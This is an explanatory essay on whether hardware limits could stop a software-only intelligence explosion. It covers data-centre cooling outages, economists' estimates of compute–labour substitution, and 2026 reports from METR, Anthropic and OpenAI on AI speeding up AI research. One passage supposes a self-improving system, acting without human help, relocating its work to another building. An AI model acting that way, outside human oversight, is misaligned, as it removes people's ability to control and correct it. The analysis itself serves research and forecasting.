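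CyrusOne restarted several chillers at reduced capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. CME reopened most of its markets on Friday morning and had everything working by the end of the day. By the time the markets opened normally on Sunday evening, CyrusOne had installed extra backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The company later changed its cold-weather procedures and put more engineers on site.

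### An overheated building in Virginia

Amazon Web Services rents out computers in groups of data centres, designed so that one group can fail without affecting the others. On 7 May 2026, several chillers failed at the same time in one of its buildings in northern Virginia. Servers switched themselves off when the temperature passed their limits, according to Amazon's status messages, which are preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was among the customers that lost service. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline.

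| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May, 7:20 pm | Chillers fail and servers begin to shut down |
| 7:48 pm | Nearly all trading on Coinbase stops |
| 8:06 pm | Amazon moves most of its services' traffic to other data centres |
| 9:29 pm | Three of the five computers that match Coinbase's trades go down |
| 8 May, 12:06 am | Coinbase gets a working majority of the five running again |
| 12:12 am | Amazon has restored power to some of the affected servers |
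| 3:49 am | Coinbase's exchange resumes full trading |
| 4:50 pm | Cooling is back to its earlier capacity |

Amazon took 21 and a half hours to restore the cooling. It had to add cooling capacity in stages and could restart racks only as fast as it could cool them, and a small number of machines were still down that night. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline* noted soon afterwards that Amazon had not explained why the cooling fell behind. The region had recently added a lot of AI hardware, which runs hotter than ordinary servers, but nobody has shown that this contributed.

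Coinbase used five computers to vote on the order of trades. Any three formed a majority, so trading could continue if two failed. But all five were in one building, because messages between buildings would have slowed trading, and the heat disabled three at once. Von Neumann's voting machines have the same weakness. Coinbase had no automatic way to move to another building, and its engineers had to rewrite some of the code during the outage. A separate fault in an Amazon messaging service then delayed reopening for most of the time between midnight and 3:49 am.

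Even so, Coinbase resumed trading 13 hours before the cooling recovered, because it had moved its computing elsewhere. CME did not move its computing and had to wait until the chillers were working again.

An AI company faces the same choice between speed and safety. Training is fastest when the GPUs are close together, but a cooling failure could then shut them all down, along with the spare servers, and wipe the backup copies of the model in neighbouring GPUs' memory. A checkpoint on a nearby disk might be inaccessible too, just as Amazon's storage volumes in the building went offline. To continue training, the company would need a recent checkpoint and enough chips in another building.

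### The heatwaves of 2026

Neither failure involved a documented heatwave, but hot weather makes cooling harder. If a simple radiator cools a rack whose coolant leaves at 55 °C and has to return at 45 °C, the water in the radiator averages 50 °C. That is 30 °C warmer than the air on a 20 °C day, but only about 12 °C warmer than air at 37.7 °C, the temperature that set a new British record for June in 2026. Heat flows roughly in proportion to this difference, so the same radiator would remove only about 40% as much heat on the hotter day. A rack that needs coolant at 30 °C could not use a radiator on such a day, because the air would heat the coolant.

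The day after that record, the University of Cambridge's AI supercomputer Dawn went offline, reportedly because the data centre's cooling failed, and users did not get full access back until 6 July, according to OpenWeather's *Too hot to compute* (2026). University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption* (2026) explains that the university was already increasing the site's power and cooling capacity, and had expected interruptions from June 2025 onwards. The site already needed more cooling, so the nine-day disruption is probably a poor guide to what would happen at a new AI data centre.

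Hospitals had similar trouble that week. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) declared a critical incident at Queen Alexandra Hospital on 24 June after several chillers failed and the heat affected computer systems, operating theatres and scanners. The chillers were running again the next day, but the trust reported that the weather was making everything take much longer than normal to cool down. It ended the incident on 27 June. The hot weather had made the failure more likely and also slowed the recovery.

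A heatwave can also hit a data centre and its backup at the same time. In July 2022, one hit two sites serving London hospitals, each meant to take over if the other failed. Durie writes in *Will extreme weather events spur a data center continuity plan review* that the outage cost £1.4 million and that better preparation could have prevented it. Staff had raised concerns about equipment as early as 2018, but requests for money to replace it failed.

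It is less clear how many AI data centres are at risk. The research firm First Street studied 97 markets in 2026 and found that 79% of the world's data centre capacity faces elevated risk from climate hazards. The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026) lists the hazards as flooding, extreme wind and wildfire. Outlook Business' *Heatwaves Add New Risks to India's AI Data Centre Expansion* (2026) includes extreme heat. That looks like a mistake, because *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) gives a separate figure for the risk from heat, drought and water shortage, which is over half of capacity. Neither figure measures how often data centres fail.

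### What heat costs a self-improving company

Interruptions from heat have so far been brief. CME's ten hours are about 0.1% of a year, the 21 and a half hours in Virginia about 0.25%, and Dawn's nine days about 2.5%. If the company in the opening example lost its only data centre for nine days during the first doubling, it would finish nine days late, plus the time needed to redo any work since the last checkpoint. It would lose less time if it had a second data centre in a different climate.

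Everyday cooling sets the company back more than these outages do. If chillers use half a kilowatt for every kilowatt of heat, a company with a fixed electricity supply can run only two thirds as many chips as it could without them. Making up that loss takes a little over half a doubling, or about seven months of work at the company's initial pace. Cooling with warmer water avoids much of the loss. Cooling also takes a roughly fixed share of the electricity, so the loss doesn't grow as the AI improves, and better software on the same chips produces no extra heat.

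Adding chips produces more heat but doesn't make each rack harder to cool. A site with a gigawatt of racks would have to circulate about 24 cubic metres of water per second, as much as a small river, through thousands of separate loops. A company can add loops as it adds racks, so the practical limit is how quickly it can build the equipment and get electricity for it. Local residents may object to the heat before a site reaches any physical limit. CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* (2026) reports that researchers think residents of Slough can probably feel the heat from the data centres there. The planet can shed only so much heat, but that limit is far higher.

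Clock speed is the one limit that AI developers have already reached. It has held for about twenty years, while computing power grew enormously in other ways. It constrains self-improvement to the extent that research steps have to happen in sequence. Developers can speed up those steps with faster memory and leaner models, but not simply by buying more GPUs.

All of this assumes that people are there to repair the cooling. In Aurora, people caused the failure but also brought in the temporary equipment that ended it. In Virginia, Amazon's engineers needed most of a day to restore the cooling. A self-improving system without robots or human help could move its work to another building, as Coinbase did, but any building whose chillers failed would stay offline.

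## Better software on a fixed number of chips

Suppose every chip works, the cooling never fails, and no new chips arrive. The company in the opening example then has to get all its progress from better software. If that progress still speeds up, the company is going through a software-only intelligence explosion. A shortage of compute is the most direct way hardware could prevent one.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This requires r, the returns to research effort, to stay above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects central estimates of r ranging from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and the error range for chess programs includes 1.

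These estimates use data from a period when AI companies were buying chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and they warn that software progress has historically depended on growing compute. If some of the past software gains needed those extra chips, r would fall once the stock stopped growing.

### Why researchers need chips to experiment

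The AI researchers in the opening example use chips only to think, but real AI researchers also use them to run experiments. To find out whether a new way of connecting a model's layers will make training cheaper, they have to train models with and without the change, usually at several sizes, and compare the results, because nobody can reliably predict the outcome by reasoning alone.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish inference compute, which runs the AI researchers, from experimental compute, which tests their ideas, and training compute, which produces the finished models. According to one estimate they cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

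If the company halves the computing power needed to run its finished models, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But it has no more computing power for experiments, so the researchers have to wait their turn to test ideas. They can use the time to plan better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Whether the software loop can run away depends largely on how much this extra thinking makes up for the experiments they can't run.

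### A number for how well thought replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model with three parts:

1. Research effort, F, combines the compute available for experiments, K, with research labour, L:
   F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).
   The weight γ, between 0 and 1, says how much compute counts. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).
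2. The quality of the algorithms, A, improves at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ. The number θ sets the overall pace, φ says how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.
3. Labour consists of the human researchers plus as many AI researchers as the inference compute can run. Better algorithms make each AI researcher cheaper, so L grows with A.

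The number σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. At σ = 0, the two inputs must be used in a fixed ratio, like buses and drivers, so extra researchers are useless without more compute. When σ is high, a company can make up for a shortage of one input by adding more of the other.

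With equal weights and the compute for experiments fixed at 1, raising research labour from 1 to 100 speeds up research by a factor of about 2, 10 or 30, depending on σ. At σ = 0.5, both exponents inside the formula are −1, so research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. At σ = 1, it is the square root of 100, which is 10. At σ = 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
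|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers can speed up the work by at most a fixed factor. The maximum rate of progress also falls over time, because each new idea takes more effort to find than the last.

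The company in the opening example needs half as much work again for each doubling of efficiency, and each doubling also doubles its AI workforce. If its experiments count for half of its research effort and the compute for them stays the same, its doublings take this long:

| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 12 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 32.3 |
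| σ = 1 | 12 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| σ = 2 | 12 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| No experiments needed | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

At σ = 1, effort has no fixed limit, but the company slows down because doubling its workforce raises its effort by only 41% while the work grows by 50%. At σ = 2, the company starts slowly and then accelerates.

Whitfill and Wu derive the general conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the effort grows, so φ + (1−γ)λ must exceed 1. The example company has a φ of about 0.42 and a λ of 1, so it meets the first condition with 1.42 and narrowly misses the second with 0.92. If σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1, meaning every advance makes the next proportional gain easier to find. A fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider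 fairly implausible.

### Two answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be easy to substitute for each other. They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

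The second version of the estimate changes one assumption. As the best models get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This version therefore counts how many experiments the size of a leading model the company could run, rather than raw compute. It gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

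The same facts can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies buy 100 times as much of it per researcher, and the leading models need 100 times as much compute to train. If we measure raw compute, a tenfold price change led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to researchers, so σ is 2. If we count full-size experiments instead, each one now costs ten times as much relative to wages, but companies still run the same number per researcher, so σ is 0.

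Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other data and assumptions:

| Data used | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a different way of calculating GPU prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. This moves it from above 1 to below 1, which changes the conclusion from "explosion possible" to "probably not". Since 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1, the data are not enough to determine which side of 1 is correct.

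The second estimate has a bigger weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were constant, getting its value wrong would not affect the estimate, because the method uses only changes. But assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of full-size experiments, one of the method's two inputs, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The 90% figure for OpenAI's experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, 27 times the ratio they assumed, although the two sources may define research differently.

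Neither estimate is conclusive, because both rest on data from only four companies, headcounts that include people who do no research, and wages partly guessed from job advertisements. They also describe a period when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for experiments.

### Would six times faster be the limit?

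Epoch AI used evidence from outside AI to argue that compute would stop a software-only explosion early. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital, such as machinery, in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, Epoch AI argued, the explosion would stop before software became even ten times as efficient.

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, answers this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that, with equal weights, an elasticity (σ) of about 0.7 would mean AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. Economists' other estimates of σ put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, so he thinks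 σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

He has several reasons for distrusting estimates from factories:

- **Range.** Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more.
- **Ability.** The estimates show what more workers achieve, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one (the median answer).
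- **Time to adapt.** Over decades, industries find new ways of working that use whatever they have in abundance, and long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks.
- **Other routes.** AI can also improve through better training data or better software around a finished model. Compute stops the explosion only if it holds back every route.

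The survey answer is a particular problem for Epoch AI's figure. If raising every researcher to the level of today's best made progress six times faster, that would already be the entire gain the figure allows, and superintelligent researchers would add nothing. But eight people's guesses are weak evidence. The point about adapting is weaker still, because researchers would also have to test new ways of working in experiments.

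Davidson's limits also depend on how he assumes today's companies balance researchers and compute. Giving the two equal weights means that 1% more researchers would help as much as 1% more compute. If a company has chosen the cheapest mix, each input's weight equals its share of research spending, and different shares give very different limits.

| Compute's share of research spending | Speed limit at σ = 0.71 | Speed limit at σ = 0.83 |
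|---|---|---|
| One third | 16 times | 243 times |
| One half | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| Two thirds | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If most of the rest went on compute, the last row is the most realistic, and even Davidson's preferred σ of 0.83 gives a limit he would call implausible. He would then have to conclude either that σ is even closer to 1 or that companies employ far too few researchers for the chips they have.

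Another problem with Epoch AI's argument is that its formula treats staff and compute alike. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, a company that kept the same staff and bought unlimited chips could also go only 5.7 times faster. Companies have expanded their compute faster than their staff for years. If σ were that low, extra chips should have become nearly useless by now and companies would have stopped buying so many, but they haven't. The argument can survive this objection if the scarce input is large experiments instead of raw compute, because those experiments have needed more compute as models have grown.

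In the early stages, the disagreement over σ matters less than the limits suggest. If a company went from a few thousand human researchers to the equivalent of a few million, it would have a thousand times as much labour. With equal weights on labour and computing, it would do research about 5 times as fast at σ = 0.71, 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. All three speedups would be dramatic, but only at σ = 1 could research speed keep rising without limit as labour grew.

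Davidson concludes that limited compute probably would not block an explosion at the start, but could well do so after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, though he calls these numbers very tentative.

### When better algorithms act like extra chips

Davidson also disputes the assumption that the compute for experiments stays fixed. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train twice as many test models of a given quality on the same chips, so its effective stock of chips for experiments doubles along with its workforce. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the example company speeds up just as it would if it needed no experiments. On this view, a low σ does not matter as long as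 the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher.

More efficient training may not let an AI company run more useful experiments, because the company wants to know what will work in its next model, and that model is getting better too. Suppose it uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for its final training run. It can then run 900 experiments that each use 1% as much compute as the final run. If training becomes twice as efficient, it can run 1,800 experiments of the old quality. But if an experiment has to use 1% of the final run's compute to be informative, the company can still run only 900, since the efficiency gain improves the test models and the final model in the same proportion.

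Davidson replies that if this objection were right, software progress would already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments close to full size than it could ten years ago, yet software progress has not slowed. That is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require such experiments, but it concerns the world's total. A single company with enough compute for 900 experiments at 1% of full size may not have reached the point where the shortage slows its progress.

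He also suggests that researchers could learn from smaller and smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, they would have to keep getting better at this. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of the final run as from a full-size one, the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But unless that fraction keeps shrinking, the number of experiments stops growing while the number of researchers continues to rise.

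Some ideas are hard to test at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level. A researcher with a small budget would have seen only part of the benefit, and might have passed over an idea with a smaller advantage. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the same problem for automated researchers. They also cite mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, as an idea that helps only at large scale.

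However, the same comparison of algorithms found that a better optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights) seemed to help equally at every scale. AI researchers with little compute could still find improvements like that, but they would probably find fewer new designs like the transformer.

Efficiency gains can also fail to help experiments. If finished models take less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers, but experiments need less compute only if they spend much of it running models instead of training them. Improving one part of the work also soon stops helping if another part stays the same. If a training run spends half its compute on each of two procedures and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run still needs 55% of the original compute. Even if that procedure needed no compute, the run would only be twice as efficient.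 Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then stalls until it can improve the rest.

### More researchers or more capable ones

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can already do everything a human researcher does. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI drops that assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, all of which must be done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of compute can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

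Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and unlimited AI labour, but AI can do only half of the tasks. The humans then concentrate on the other half, and their work on those tasks limits the company's total research. With Tadepalli's baseline value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, the company can do at most 5.9 times as much research as the humans could alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times.

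Suppose instead that AI can do every task, but the company's chips can supply only as much labour as another 1,000 people. The company then has the labour of 2,000 researchers, and further gains in capability add nothing. Only greater efficiency can increase the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips.

Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each kind of progress, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, which means each doubling of total research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

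To measure capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and tracks the length at which AI succeeds 50% of the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting r is 3.45, well above 1.

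Both numbers are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

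The model has three large gaps. It leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient, although such judgement might be what produces more progress from scarce experiments. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it does not describe fully automated research.

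The first gap could change the result. Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff alone, which credits the staff with gains that also needed more chips. Cunningham and colleagues would instead divide by the average growth of all research inputs, weighted by spending. If half of the spending went on compute for experiments, and this compute grew 3.3-fold a year like the overall stock of chips, r for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.90. This is a rough illustration, but even a modest correction would turn acceleration into a slowdown.

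Other calculations also put today's feedback below the threshold at which it would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has about three fifths of the strength it would need, though they find that it has been getting stronger. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, including experiments, training compute and data, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

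### Why infinite growth needs cycles of almost no length

In these models, an r that stays above 1 leads to infinite progress by a fixed date. Ord shows that this result comes from treating improvement as continuous. Real progress comes in cycles, because someone has to finish an improvement before the next system can benefit from it. Each cycle adds a finite amount of progress. Infinite progress by that date would therefore require infinitely many cycles, and their lengths would have to shrink towards zero.

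The cycles also have to shrink fast enough for their total length to stay finite. In Solomonoff's argument each cycle is half as long as the one before, which is fast enough. If the nth cycle instead lasts 12/n months, the first five last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. These cycles also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. A hundred would take a little over five years and a thousand about seven and a half, and infinitely many would never be finished.

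The size of the gain per cycle hardly matters for this result. Growth cannot become infinite if the cycles shrink too slowly, even if the gains increase enormously from one cycle to the next. Small or even diminishing gains can make growth infinite if the cycles shrink fast enough and the gains add up without limit. Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion would normally involve growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

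Such growth could still be extremely fast. If a company's efficiency rose by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, although it would never become infinite.

With a fixed number of chips, shortening a training run leaves less computation for each model. Suppose the company trains each new model for three months and then doubles the efficiency of training. It can now train an equally good model in six weeks or a better one in three months, but it can't get the full gain in both speed and quality. Each halving of the training time uses up a doubling of efficiency. A company with more chips could shorten the run without lowering quality, at least until the chips spent most of their time waiting for data from one another.

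Nobody knows how short a cycle could become. Ord recommends that AI companies report how long their cycles take, because a measured r above 1 is not enough to tell whether growth will keep accelerating. If the shortest possible cycle were one week and each cycle improved efficiency by 10%, efficiency would still grow about 140-fold in a year.

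## What AI laboratories reported in 2026 about their own speed-up

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released figures on how much AI helps them build better AI. None of them works with a fixed number of chips, so the figures can't show whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible. But they give some idea of whether a shortage of compute already holds research back. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects the current trend to lead to AI that develops its own successor only if there is "enough compute".

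So far, the amount of code AI writes has grown far more than the pace at which models improve. People who cite the laboratories' figures often confuse these two measures with each other or with how much faster research goes.

### Eight times the code, a quarter more experiments

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. A small example shows why models might not improve nearly eight times as fast.

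Suppose ten researchers share enough chips to run five experiments at once, and each researcher works on one experiment at a time. Each experiment takes two days of planning and analysis, four days of writing code and four days of running on the chips. The group finishes one experiment per day, and the chips are busy 80% of the time. Then AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, start writing the code eight times as fast.

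| Days for one experiment | Before agents | With agents and plenty of chips | With agents and the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Writing code | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for chips | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Running | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Experiments the group finishes per day | 1 | 1.54 | 1.25 |

The chips can finish only 1.25 experiments per day, so the group gets 25% more done. It would get no more done even if the agents wrote the code instantly. If half of a model's improvement comes from experiments and the other half from training on more chips, the models improve only 12.5% faster.

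Agents can also shorten the queue, for example by catching bugs before a run starts. If they halved the number of chips the experiments need, nobody in the example would have to wait.

Researchers' own work on each experiment falls from six days to two and a half, so by that measure they are 2.4 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reaches a similar conclusion from Anthropic's figure. If the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the estimate covers only researchers' output, and the example shows that the number of experiments can grow much less.

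Claims about productivity also depend on how it is defined. After Anthropic suggested that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a strict test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. To meet it, Anthropic would have to be just as happy to have no AI but staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considered that very unlikely.

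### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training and compute, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

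METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, to measure how fast models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

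METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes contributed 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. Waiting for chips could be one reason the company speeds up less, but so could time spent on decisions, reviews and meetings.

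METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have mattered, because training compute could have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much as before, and METR's statement does not cover the chips Anthropic uses for experiments. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in their analysis, growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR and the economists could both be right if Anthropic spent the extra money on experiments, staff and AI agents.

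METR also asked whether a shortage of experimental compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would hold Anthropic back. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

Outsiders can't check this part, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies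 how to go faster.

Anthropic had reasons to welcome the result. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, a call that sounds more urgent if progress is speeding up. METR relies on AI companies for access and accepts free use of their models. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for one.

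There are also doubts about the measurement. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, mentions other sceptics, including two who work for Anthropic's rivals, one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. They object that the public evidence is thin, or that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' abilities. The second objection matters most for hardware, because if each step forward takes more compute than the last, progress will slow when the supply of chips stops growing.

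### OpenAI's agents and the chips they leave free

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents finish a task with no human help. OpenAI was measuring its own research, and it sells the agents whose work it measured. It also wants the law to require AI companies to publish figures like these.

| Type of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
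| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. People still supplied nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed some ideas with an agent.

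At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least about $23,000 worth. Each day, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher, 11 times as much as in May. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) compares this with a measure of results, OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, on which frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year.

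That is only 17% faster, despite 11 times as much work by agents. But the two index figures cover different periods, and agents did most of their extra work after May, too late to affect many of the models in the index. The models that OpenAI releases in 2027 would be a better test.

The best evidence on whether OpenAI is short of chips is its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for its progress and expects it may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's stock of chips had also grown a lot since 2025, so nobody can tell from this whether the agents or the chips caused the increase.

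On 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model only on more secure systems, which provided something closer to an experiment. Over the following week, in the training and experiments that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

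Researchers evidently had other work ready for the chips, as you would expect if experiments were queuing. But this doesn't show how useful that work was, because researchers will usually find something to run on an idle GPU, even if the result hardly matters.

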